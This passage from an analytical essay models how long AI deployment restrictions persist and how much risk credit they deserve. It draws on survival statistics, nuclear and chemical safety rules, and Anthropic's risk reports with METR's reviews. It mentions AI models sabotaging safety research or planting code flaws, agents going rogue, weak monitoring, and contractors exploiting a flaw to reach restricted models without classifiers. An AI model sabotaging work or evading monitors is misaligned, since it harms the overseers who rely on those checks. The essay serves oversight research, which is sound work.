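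Treating the median as a known end date gives a restriction too little credit. A restriction certain to end at month 6 would get 22.5% credit over the 24 months. One with the same median but a random end date gets 30%, because it has a one-in-four chance of lasting beyond a year, and those cases prevent a lot of exposure.

### When use is growing

Growth in use reduces the credit because the restriction is most likely to be in force early, when there is less use to prevent. Suppose unrestricted exposure doubles every six months and the restriction always keeps exposure at a tenth of that level. This growth rate is not extreme. It amounts to sixteenfold growth in two years, and traffic on OpenAI's API grew about twentyfold in the two years to October 2025.

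In this example, unrestricted exposure doubles every six months while persistence halves, so their product stays constant. If unrestricted exposure starts at 1 unit a month, the restriction prevents an expected 0.9 units every month, or 21.6 units over 24 months. Total exposure without the restriction would have been 15 ÷ 0.1155, or about 130 units, so the credit is about 17%.

| Illustrative horizon | Credit with steady use | Credit if use doubles every 6 months |
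|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 75% |
| 6 months | 65% | 62% |
| 12 months | 49% | 42% |
| 24 months | 30% | 17% |
| 36 months | 21% | 6% |

Over three months, growth hardly matters and the restriction should get most of its 90% credit, but over three years, with growth, it should get almost none. Applying the three-month credit to a three-year assessment could cause a larger error than any plausible mistake about how tight the restriction was at launch.

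A fixed cap does only slightly better than a proportional one, because most of the exposure comes after the lapse, when neither cap applies. If the restriction held exposure at 0.1 units a month however fast demand grew, the 24-month credit would be 18% instead of 17%.

### Several restrictions at once

Suppose a model launches with one limit on users and another on tools. Each cuts exposure by 90%, so together they leave 1% of it. If use is steady and each limit has a median time to lapse of six months, the 24-month credit depends on whether they lapse separately or together.

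If the two lapses are independent, the combined credit is 46%. If a single decision ends both restrictions, it is 33%, barely above the 30% for one restriction alone. A second restriction helps mainly when it outlasts the first, which it may not. For example, in the same announcement, Anthropic opened its Chrome browser extension to every paid plan and let it act without approval for each step.

Gradual loosening raises the credit in a similar way. Suppose the developer widens access from 10% to 50% of unrestricted exposure, and later to 100%, with a median wait of six months before each step. The 24-month credit is then about 44%. An analyst would give the restriction too little credit by recording the first widening as a complete lapse, and too much by recording no change until the second.

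### Estimating persistence from a few cases

An analyst can estimate the lapse rate, which has so far been assumed, by pooling similar restrictions and counting the total months they were in force, T, and the number that lapsed, k. The standard estimate of a constant rate is k/T, as *Generalized inferential models for censored data* (2019) sets out. Five lapses in 60 restriction-months give a rate of 1/12 a month, which implies that e^(−1), or 37%, of such restrictions last at least a year.

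This treats the estimated rate as if it were exact. A Bayesian analyst instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the data. One common choice is a prior proportional to 1/rate, which gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates. Averaging e^(−λt) over the updated distribution gives:

S(t) = (T/(T + t))^k

This is a Lomax distribution, which *A Predictive Approach to Bayesian Nonparametric Survival Analysis* (2022) obtains for the same kind of data, with extra terms for a more informative prior. With five lapses in 60 months, the probability that a restriction is still in force after one year is now (60/72)^5, or 40%.

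| Months since launch | Persistence with the rate fixed at 1/12 | Persistence allowing for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 37% | 40% |
| 24 | 14% | 19% |
| 36 | 5% | 10% |

The gap widens with time because the true lapse rate might be well below 1/12, and most restrictions that last a long time have low rates. The 24-month credit for a 90% restriction rises only from 39% to 42%, so the simpler formula may be good enough for short horizons.

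The uncertainty about the rate itself is much larger. With five lapses in 60 months, the 90% range for the lapse rate is about 3% to 15% a month, which puts one-year persistence anywhere from 67% down to 16%. An analyst should report that range along with the single figure of 40%.

Pooling also assumes that the lapses are independent. If all five came from a single policy change at one company, they are closer to one observation than to five. One lapse in 12 restriction-months implies the same average rate, but the 90% range for one-year persistence would be an almost uninformative 5% to 95%.

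The choice of prior matters when there are so few cases. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, raises the exponent from k to k + 1 and lowers the one-year figure from 40% to 33%. With no lapses at all, the 1/rate prior breaks down and implies that restrictions last forever. The flat prior still gives T/(T + t), so a group of restrictions with 24 months in force and no lapses would have a 67% chance of lasting another year.

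### Restrictions still in force, and famous ones

Restrictions that haven't lapsed still provide information. Their durations are right-censored, meaning that the analyst knows only their minimum length. Each one adds the months it has lasted so far to T and nothing to k.

Suppose five restrictions lapsed after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 months, and two others are still in force after 12 and 18 months. Together the seven were in force for 60 months, with five lapses, which gives the 40% above.

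| Treatment of the two still in force | Lapses | Months | One-year persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count their months only | 5 | 60 | 40% |
| Pretend they lapsed today | 7 | 60 | 28% |
| Leave them out | 5 | 30 | 19% |

Leaving them out cuts the estimate by more than half.

A related bias affects any list compiled from announcements that restrictions have ended. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* illustrates this bias with COVID-19 deaths. In a sample of people who had died by April 5, 2020, anyone whose symptoms began on March 31 must have died within five days, so the time from symptoms to death looks shorter than it was. Similarly, a restriction set in September 2026 could appear in a December 2026 list of lapses only if it had lasted three months or less.

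Sampling only restrictions in force today has the opposite effect, because long-lasting restrictions are more likely to be in force on any given day. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* describes this as length-biased sampling. If developers set new restrictions at a steady pace and every restriction has the same constant lapse rate, those in force on a random day will have an average total lifetime twice that of all restrictions. If the median lifetime of all restrictions is six months, their average is 8.7 months, while the sample's average is about 17.

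The analyst also has to exclude time before observation began. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* calls the error of including it immortality bias, because a patient who enters a study late could not have been recorded as dying earlier. Suppose a researcher finds three restrictions, each 20 months old, follows them for six months, and sees one lapse at the end. The correct observation time is 18 months, because any restriction that lapsed during the earlier 60 months never entered the sample. Counting those months as well would cut the estimated lapse rate to less than a quarter of its correct value.

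Neither of the two earlier tables of restrictions gives usable values of T and k, because one over-represents restrictions that lapsed and the other over-represents those that lasted.

### Restrictions with different lapse rates

A single lapse rate is also unrealistic because restrictions differ. Suppose half lapse at a rate of 0.25 a month and last four months on average, while the other half lapse at a rate of 0.02 a month and last 50 months on average. The average lapse rate at launch is 0.135 a month.

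| Months since launch | Persistence of the mixed group | Persistence using the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42% | 20% |
| 24 | 31% | 4% |

After a year, 94% of the surviving restrictions are the durable kind, and the group's lapse rate has fallen to 0.034. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that this drift toward the lowest rate holds generally. It also applies to a single restriction with a constant but unknown rate, because each month without a lapse is evidence that the rate is low, even if the restriction has not become any sturdier.

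An analyst can therefore raise their estimate of a restriction's remaining life as it ages, even if commercial pressure on it is growing. Ord finds that this remains true in the long run if the underlying rate of lapse rises as a power of time, but not if it rises exponentially. The rate must also be one that could be very close to zero, because the effect eventually fades if every restriction faces some minimum rate of lapse.

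Identifying a new restriction's type is better than averaging over both types. Over 24 months with steady use, a 90% cut should get a credit of 15% if the restriction is fragile and 71% if it is durable. The average, 43%, is wrong for both types. Scope may help identify the type, because in the earlier cases limits on a narrow ability such as voice cloning tended to outlast limits on a whole flagship model.

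An analyst who knows only how long a restriction has lasted can use a cruder method from the astrophysicist Richard Gott, which Ord describes. If the present is a random moment in the restriction's life, the restriction has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again, and a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Of 313 world leaders in office when Gott published the method, about 94% left within the predicted range.

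The vetting requirement on Anthropic's Mythos models has lasted about eight months, so the method's 95% range for how much longer it will last is six days to 26 years. The method is well calibrated but almost useless for planning. Ord notes that any further information about what is being predicted changes the answer.

### When the cause of a lapse is tied to the event rate

Multiplying an average event rate by an average exposure works only if the two are unrelated. Learning and competition, the rival explanations for why restrictions loosen, imply different relationships between event rate and exposure.

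Suppose a model causes either 1 or 3 harmful events per million agent-hours, with equal probability. The restriction is equally likely to lapse early or to hold. The model runs for 20 million agent-hours if the restriction lapses early, about as many as with no restriction, and 5 million if it holds. Without a restriction, the expected number of events would be 2 × 20, or 40.

| Relationship | Calculation | Expected events | Credit |
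|---|---|---|---|
| Early lapse goes with the low rate | ½(1 × 20) + ½(3 × 5) | 17.5 | 56% |
| No relationship | 2 × 12.5 | 25 | 38% |
| Early lapse goes with the high rate | ½(3 × 20) + ½(1 × 5) | 32.5 | 19% |

The restriction is equally persistent in all three rows, but it receives three times as much credit in the first row as in the last. Knowing exactly how long restrictions last would not be enough to determine which row applies.

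The first row describes a developer that tests the model during the restricted period and opens access early only if the model proves safe. The last row could describe a developer under commercial pressure. A more capable model attracts more customers and may also do more damage when it goes wrong, so the models with the strongest demand for wider access could also have the highest event rates.

Real tests fall somewhere in between. If the developer identifies the model's event rate correctly 80% of the time and decides accordingly, the expected number of events is 20.5 and the credit is 49%. At 50% accuracy, which is no better than a coin toss, the expected number returns to 25. An analyst using the first row therefore needs evidence that the developer's tests can distinguish the two kinds of model.

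The credit formula also assumes that a restriction is no more likely to lapse when unrestricted use would be high. If developers tend to lift restrictions when demand surges, a restriction will be missing when it would have prevented the most use, and the formula will give it too much credit.

### What a delay is worth if safeguards improve

Learning can also change the event rate itself, because a developer that keeps a model restricted may use the time to build better safeguards. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives the value of a short delay in a model of catastrophic risk:

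value of a month = mA − w

Hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. In the formula, m is the rate at which a month of safety work lowers all later hazard, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard from waiting a month. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the formula to pauses in AI development. It also applies to a delay in widening access if the delay postpones use without otherwise changing it.

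Suppose wide access would bring 20 expected events, and delaying it by a month adds 0.2 because the restricted model continues to operate. If safety work during that month lowers the later event rate by 5%, it prevents 1 expected event, and the delay reduces the total by 0.8. If the work lowers the rate by only 0.5%, it prevents 0.1 events, and the delay increases the total by 0.1.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The probability of catastrophe over an 18-month period of rapid AI progress is 75%, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers it to 40%. Both probabilities are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the 8.3% so that the model would reproduce them. The results are therefore little evidence of how productive safety research is.

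A month's delay helps most at the start of the scenario. From about month 16 it does harm, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. An early month of delay helps more than twice as much if the developer moves the compute from capability research into safety research.

Improving safeguards can be added to the credit formula by letting the event rate r change with time:

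credit = ∫ r·S(x_U − x_R) dt ÷ ∫ r·x_U dt

This version is correct when the event rate would fall at the same pace with or without the restriction. If the rate falls by about 5% a month, the 24-month credit for the standard example (a 90% cut, a six-month median and steady use) rises from 30% to 38%, because the risk is highest in the early months, when the restriction is most likely to be in place.

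If safeguards instead improve only while the restriction is in force, the credit rises to 45%. This assumption is generous, because a developer can keep improving safeguards after a wide release. The extra credit should cover only improvements that would not have happened without the restriction.

### Restrictions that come back

The persistence formula treats a lapse as permanent, which is wrong for a hosted model whose developer can restore a limit. The simplest correction adds a return rate μ, the probability per month that a lapsed restriction comes back. In the long run:

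share of time restricted = μ ÷ (λ + μ)

The formula holds because lapses and returns must happen equally often over a long period, so the restricted share times the lapse rate λ must equal the unrestricted share times the return rate μ. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the fraction of time a repairable machine is working.

If the median time to lapse is six months and a lapsed restriction returns after 12 months on average, the long-run share of time in force is 0.083 ÷ (0.116 + 0.083), or 42%. A new restriction starts in force, so the probability that it is in force is above 42% at first. Over the first 24 months, a 90% cut would get a credit of 49%, compared with 30% if the restriction could never return.

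This is probably too generous to the restrictions that developers and governments have reimposed so far, because a reimposed restriction may not last as long as the original. The government's shutdown of Fable 5 kept the model offline for 19 days. If reimposed restrictions last one month on average and the gaps between them average 12 months, a model is restricted 1/13 of the time in the long run, or about 8%.

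Publishing a model's weights sets the return rate for access to zero. Even if each lapse has only a 10% chance of being permanent, the restriction will eventually lapse for good. But with the same six-month median time to a lapse and 12-month gaps, that takes about 16 years on average, so it hardly affects a two-year estimate. Irreversible lapses matter more when the developer has said it intends to publish the weights.

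### People who get an equivalent model elsewhere

A developer can keep a restriction in force and still fail to keep a capability from someone who finds a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this by giving each group its own rate λ of obtaining an adequate substitute, whether by theft, by distillation or from a competitor. The model discounts later access at a rate ρ, so that a year of access counts for less the further off it is. Under withholding, a group's expected discounted access is:

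A = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ))

Suppose the group obtains a substitute at time T. Its access from then on, discounted at rate ρ, is e^(−ρT)/ρ. If the substitute arrives at a constant rate λ, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). Immediate release would give the group 1/ρ, so withholding removes a share ρ/(λ + ρ) of its discounted access. This is the credit formula for a complete ban, with discounting in place of a fixed horizon.

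Commey's illustrative example uses a yearly discount rate of 0.35. Sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate of 0.95, and defenders, such as the maintainers of open-source software, at 0.70. Under withholding, adversaries have 2.09 years of discounted access and defenders have 1.90, out of a maximum of 2.86. Withholding removes 27% of the adversaries' access and 33% of the defenders'. It holds back defenders more whenever adversaries find substitutes faster.

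Commey assumes that the developer keeps its commitment. If the developer's restriction can also lapse, its lapse rate adds to the group's substitution rate, because people gain access as soon as either the lapse or the substitution happens. If the median time to lapse is six months, the lapse rate is 1.39 a year.

| Group | Yearly substitution rate | Access removed if the restriction never lapses | Access removed with a six-month median |
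|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 100% | 20% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 33% | 14% |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 27% | 13% |

The possibility of a lapse changes the estimate most for opportunistic attackers, who have no other route to the capability. A permanent restriction excludes them almost completely, and this may account for most of its safety value. If the median time to lapse is six months, they lose only slightly more access than everyone else.

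These percentages depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year instead of 35%, permanent withholding would remove only 5% of the adversaries' discounted access, because a delay of about a year is small compared with the decades that follow. Commey also gives a version with a fixed horizon, which is easier to interpret. After one year of withholding, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute.

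Some restrictions aim to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic's Project Glasswing did. For this to work, defenders have to deploy their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the general release. With a deployment rate μ and a window of τ years, Commey puts the probability at:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's baseline defender deployment rate of μ = 2.5 a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time and a three-month window about 42%. A window that may lapse at any time, with a median length of six months, succeeds 52% of the time. If the defenders' deployment rate is low (μ = 0.5) and the adversaries' substitution rate is high (λ = 4), even a one-year window succeeds only 11% of the time.

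Commey presents the rates as assumptions and says nobody has measured how long each group needs to obtain a substitute. The paper gives the dates of five model releases, but the rates can't be derived from them. The mathematical model also treats each group's access as independent, although a single leak could give everyone the same AI model on the same day.

### The chance of at least one event

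For catastrophes, the analyst may care more about the chance of at least one event than about the expected number. If the exposure is known and the expected number is H, that chance is 1 − e^(−H), as in the first section. When a restriction might lapse, the exposure is uncertain, and calculating H from the expected exposure overstates the chance.

Suppose the event rate is 0.1 per million agent-hours, and the restriction is equally likely to hold or lapse. Exposure is 5 million agent-hours if it holds and 20 million if it lapses, so the expected number of events is 0.5 or 2, for an average of 1.25.

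| | Using the average exposure | Averaging over both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Chance of at least one | 71% | 63% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.9% | 2.6% |

Each additional unit of exposure adds less to the chance of at least one event, because an event may already have occurred. The high-exposure outcome therefore raises the average exposure by more than it raises the average probability. *Choice of mixture Poisson models based on Extreme value theory* (2022) notes more generally that when the underlying rate is uncertain, both zero events and large numbers of events become more likely than in the simple model.

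The difference disappears for very rare events. At a rate of 0.001 events per million agent-hours, both methods would give a chance of about 1.24%. Using the average exposure is safe as long as the expected number of events would stay far below one even if the restriction lapsed immediately. Otherwise, the analyst should calculate the probability for each possible lapse date and then average the results. Using the average exposure in that case would understate the chance of a year with no events and greatly understate the chance of a year with many.

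## How existing risk assessments credit restrictions

Risk assessors rarely estimate how long a restriction will last, and tend to use one of three substitutes instead. US radioactive-waste regulators stop counting some controls after a fixed number of years. Anthropic's risk reports describe how the company's models are deployed at about the time of writing. Some safety researchers propose revising an assessment whenever one of its assumptions changes.

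### Time limits in radioactive-waste rules

Radioactive waste can stay dangerous for thousands of years, far longer than anyone can expect a government to guard it. US rules therefore distinguish between how long an operator must maintain a control and how long a safety calculation may rely on it.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule for low-level waste, 10 CFR 61.59, requires the government body that owns a closed disposal site to control access, monitor the surroundings and do minor upkeep. But these institutional controls "may not be relied upon for more than 100 years" after the owner takes over the site.

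The limit affects how operators bury the waste. If the waste will decay to an acceptable hazard level within 100 years, it needs no special protection against someone digging there later. Longer-lived waste must be buried deeper, or under barriers designed to last 500 years.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar rule, 40 CFR 191.14, for spent nuclear fuel and other long-lived waste. Operators should maintain active controls, such as guards, repairs and monitoring, for as long as practicable, but their calculations, which cover 10,000 years, can't count these controls for more than 100 years. The EPA says the rule is meant to provide confidence that a site will comply over the long term. The 100-year limit is based on a judgment about institutions rather than a measured failure rate.

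Markers, archives and land-use rules count as passive controls, which the EPA treats differently. The Department of Energy claimed credit for them in 1996, when it applied to open the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository in New Mexico for waste from nuclear weapons production. The main worry was that someone looking for oil or gas would drill into the waste. Under the EPA's criteria for the site, the department could assume less drilling if it showed that markers and records would endure and that people would understand them. The credit could last several hundred years at most and could never reduce the assumed chance of drilling to zero.

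The department claimed that markers and records would prevent 99% of drilling for 600 years after the guards left. The EPA certified the site in 1998 but refused to credit the markers and records, because the department had not derived the figure through a formal process for collecting expert judgment. The site met the safety limits without the credit, but the department still had to plan for the markers.

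The refusal made little difference to the department because, at a steady drilling rate, preventing 99% of drilling for 600 years removes only about 6% of the drilling expected over 10,000 years. A regulator's refusal to count a one-year restriction would matter much more to a developer whose case for releasing a model depended on it.

### Credit caps in chemical plants

Chemical engineers limit the size of the credit instead of its duration. In layer of protection analysis, they multiply how often something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose a cooling pump fails once every ten years, an operator misses the resulting alarm one time in ten, and a relief valve sticks one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

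To count in this calculation, a safeguard must be able to stop the accident by itself, work independently of the other safeguards, and be auditable. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's standard guide (2001) says that training, written procedures and warning signs do not normally qualify on their own. An operator's response to an alarm can qualify if the alarm is clear, the action is simple and there is enough time. Analysts usually assume that this response fails at least one time in ten, although the guide sometimes allows more credit when the operator has longer to act.

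By this standard, a line in an AI company's terms of use would get no credit unless the company could detect violations and stop them. A request for human approval resembles an alarm response, so an analyst could credit it with stopping up to 90% of dangerous actions. That would be far too generous for the coding agents described earlier, because the testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. A cap rules out the most optimistic claims, but an analyst who uses it as an estimate can still be badly wrong.

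The independence requirement is also useful for AI. If one product manager can remove both a usage cap and an approval step, a risk model should not count them as separate layers when estimating how long they will last.

### Choosing a time limit for an AI restriction

A time limit is easy to apply and hard to dispute, which is useful when the developer doing the calculation wants a low risk estimate. But it gives the right credit only by chance. For example, the restriction from the mathematical examples cuts exposure by 90% and has a median time to lapse of six months, so its credit over 24 months of steady use is about 30%.

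| Months for which the analyst gives full credit | Credit over 24 months |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 12 | 45% |
| 24 | 90% |

A limit of about eight months gives the correct credit here, but not if use doubles every six months. The correct credit then falls to 17%, which requires a limit of about 11 and a half months. The limit has to be longer because the restriction has a small chance of surviving into the later, busier months, when it would prevent a lot of use.

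An eight-month limit would give too little credit to OpenAI's restriction on Voice Engine, which lasted at least 21 months, and far too much to the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol, which lasted 13 days. To handle such differences, a regulator could borrow from the EPA's approach to markers by setting a short default limit and letting developers apply for a longer one. The developer would have to show why its restriction would last, using kinds of evidence the regulator had specified in advance.

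### What Anthropic's reports assume about deployment

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published several reports on the risk of its models taking harmful actions that nobody asked for, such as sabotaging safety research or planting flaws in code. The four reports compared here describe this risk in words instead of calculating a probability. Each depends on assumptions about who uses the models and how.

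| Report | Models | Assumption about use outside Anthropic | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Rival developers and governments make limited use of them | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | The public, governments and technology companies use it substantially | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Access is too limited for outside use to need analysis | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
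| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Outside use is smaller and more cautious than use at Anthropic | Low |

In the first report, Anthropic (2025) mostly relied on evidence up to August 20, 2025, and finalized the text 67 days later. By then it had released two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic disclosed that it had found neither met the conditions for the report to apply, so the finished report did not cover its newest models.

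The most useful part of the report for an exposure estimate is its closing table, which lists the claims that the conclusion depends on and gives an example of what would undermine each one. Some of the examples are precise, such as a new model whose reinforcement learning involves at least five times as many episodes as its predecessor's, or a risky deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing.

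The claims about outside use were vaguer. One was that no major government relied on Claude heavily enough for it to influence high-stakes decisions. Another was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale. Anthropic would reconsider the second claim if it learned credible information to the contrary and could not or did not stop the use by enforcing its terms. It had not set a number of accounts or hours that would trigger a review.

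### An assumption that changed within months

Anthropic soon dropped the assumption that no rival used Claude at scale. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, the company removed that claim from the table and said it expected major technology companies to use Opus 4.6 substantially, including "in some cases, other frontier AI developers".

Anthropic also lowered its confidence in two protections against a model manipulating government decisions. It downgraded governments' restricted use of AI from a "strong" mitigating factor in October to a "moderate" one, and monitoring of government use from "moderate" to "weak". It rated the overall risk very low but not negligible in both reports.

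An unchanged overall rating can be reasonable. Anthropic judged that most of the danger came from its own use of its models, where the models have the most access, and it still analyzed the risk of sabotage at rival developers as a separate pathway. But the reports give no weights for the factors, so an outsider can't calculate how much the weaker protections should have changed the total. A rating in words may also be too coarse to reflect even a large increase in exposure.

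The change also suggests that assumptions about customers' behavior may deserve little credit. In October, Anthropic noted that its terms of service barred customers from using Claude to develop competing frontier models. It acknowledged that privacy limited its ability to enforce the ban, but thought the terms would probably prevent large, long-running use for this purpose. The February forecast means that the ban was a poor guide to how much rivals would use Claude overall, though it does not prove that anyone broke the ban, since rivals can use Claude for other work.

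Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish a new report every three to six months. A restriction with a median lifetime of six months has a 29% chance of lapsing before the next report if the interval is three months, and a 50% chance if it is six. An analyst who assumes that a 90% cut in exposure holds until the next report would expect 10% of the unrestricted exposure. The correct average is 24% over three months and 35% over six, so even a short reporting interval can leave the estimate too low by a factor of two or three.

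### Full credit for Mythos Preview's limited release

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) gave a deployment restriction full credit. It did not consider the risk from outside use of Mythos Preview because Anthropic judged that the model's limited release had reduced that risk so much. The report analyzed six ways the model could cause harm through its use at Anthropic and left out the two involving rival developers and governments.

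Anthropic gave less credit to limits on the model inside the company. Mythos Preview could not manage access controls there, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions in the analysis. Anthropic therefore wrote that it could not rely solely on limited access to rule out any of the six.

Leaving external use out of the risk estimate makes little difference while that use is small. Suppose that unrestricted external use would carry as much risk as internal use, and that the limited release removes 99% of the external risk. Leaving out the remaining 1% makes the total about 1% too low. If the developer widened access to a tenth of the unrestricted level, the total would be 9% too low, and with full access it would be 50% too low.

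Anthropic widened access to Mythos Preview from about 50 partner organizations to about 200 by early June. The April report says Anthropic would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could change the result, but it does not list wider release of the same model as a reason to do so. The training condition would have covered the public release in June, because that was a new model, Fable 5, but not the increase in Mythos Preview's partners.

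A condition as simple as "we will redo this analysis before the model has more than 100 customer organizations" would have fixed the problem. It would also have made full credit easier to defend in April, because readers would have known when that credit expired.

### Coverage dates and the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 again includes external use in its analysis. Anthropic argues that catastrophic harm is less likely from external use than from use inside the company, and that such harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, the reason is that outsiders probably use the models less, and in more conservative ways.

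Anthropic bases its argument on how likely each kind of misalignment is, how much harm it could cause, and how likely safeguards are to prevent that harm. The amount of outside use affects the argument only through a claim that supports the part about safeguards. If outside use grew tenfold, an analyst could revise that claim but would have no exposure figure to multiply by ten.

Anthropic published the report on August 14, 2026, and it covers the company's models and safeguards as of July 15. A stated date is an improvement because readers can see which changes the assessment can't have included. One such change came on the day of publication, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. A week later, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code, and from September 1 some of them could use Fable with no data retention.

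These changes did not necessarily raise the risk. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode stopped more dangerous commands than human approval did. But by September, the July assessment's description of deployment was out of date in at least three respects.

### What METR's reviews add

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and thought the same would hold for other models that met the report's conditions. It asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming assumptions that METR's conclusion depended on. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

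METR also wanted the report to say which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. Doing the same for restrictions would help, because a reader can't tell from a list of ten safeguards whether losing one would matter.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is more skeptical of the safeguards. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. Based on examples withheld from the public version, they suspected that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence.

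If the reviewers are right, a risk model should give the July safeguards much less credit than the low overall rating might suggest. It should also assume that the low rating will expire soon, because a limit on a model's abilities ends when the developer trains a more capable model. The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although the company removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

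METR had more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI dangerously speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July. A point-in-time assessment can therefore be wrong even for the date it describes.

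METR has also used snapshots in its own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of February 16 to March 16. Because the window has an end date, readers can tell that applying the result to April is extrapolation.

### Eleven months without classifiers

A snapshot can also be wrong because a safeguard it describes isn't working. Since May 2025, Anthropic has deployed some models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which covered the company's August report.

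About 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. A software flag meant only for internal use caused this by switching off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer saw the unblocked traffic.

The February risk report had listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among Anthropic's protections. The contractors were in effect exempt, but outside vendors had vetted them. Many of those vendors could not have screened out even a low-resource attacker. Anthropic later wrote that someone trying to build a weapon could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

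After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written.

| Result of the check | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |

Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found a few conversations with potentially dangerous uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

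That conclusion is plausible, but it is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could have done. If the check would have caught every case of misuse, finding none in 133 million exchanges would put the upper limit on the misuse rate at about one case per 44 million exchanges (by the rule of three). But almost all of those exchanges came from people doing paid work. We can infer that few contractors tried to misuse the models, but much less about how often someone who took the job for that purpose would have succeeded.

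The February report had not considered these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk as of February from very low to low, and said the discovery made it more likely that similar gaps existed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. Analysts should be careful not to penalize Anthropic relative to developers that have disclosed no gaps, since those developers may not have looked for any.

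The limits on Mythos Preview also lapsed through the same contractor platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors added little to total use, but a list of approved organizations would not have included them.

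### Allowing for gaps nobody has found

A record of announced changes would have shown Anthropic's classifiers in force throughout those 11 months. The persistence figure in a risk model is usually based on such records, so it needs a second factor for the chance that a restriction is in force on paper but not in practice:

effective persistence = recorded persistence × (1 − share of time with a gap)

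If a safeguard works for 36 months on average before a gap opens, and the gap takes 11 months to find, the safeguard has a gap for 11 ÷ (36 + 11), or 23%, of the time. The 36 months is invented, because one case provides almost no information about how often gaps open. If the average were 12 months, the share would be 48%.

The formula assumes that a gap disables the whole restriction. When the gap affects only one route to the model, as it did here, the analyst should also multiply the share of time it is open by the fraction of use that takes that route. Suppose a classifier normally blocks 95% of dangerous requests, 10% of all dangerous requests come through the affected route, and the gap is open 23% of the time. The share of dangerous requests that get through then rises from 5% to 7.2%.

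That may still be too optimistic, because attackers look for gaps. If half of all dangerous requests moved to the open route whenever a gap existed, about 16% would get through on average. A route's share of ordinary traffic is therefore a poor guide to how much a gap there matters for deliberate misuse. It is a better guide for accidents, because they don't involve anyone looking for the weakest route.

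Engineers face the same problem with equipment such as relief valves, which can fail without anyone noticing until they are needed, so they test the equipment regularly. If tests always find a fault, the average fault lasts about half the interval between tests. A developer could similarly test every route each month by sending a harmless request that should trigger the classifier. A gap would then last half a month on average, and in the example, the share of time with a gap would fall from 23% to 1.4%.

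Monthly tests would have to cover every route, including those the safety team did not think of as deployment. Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms, so a test program based on it would have missed them too. An inventory of everyone who can send requests to a model, compiled from billing records and access keys, would be a better starting point than a list of products.

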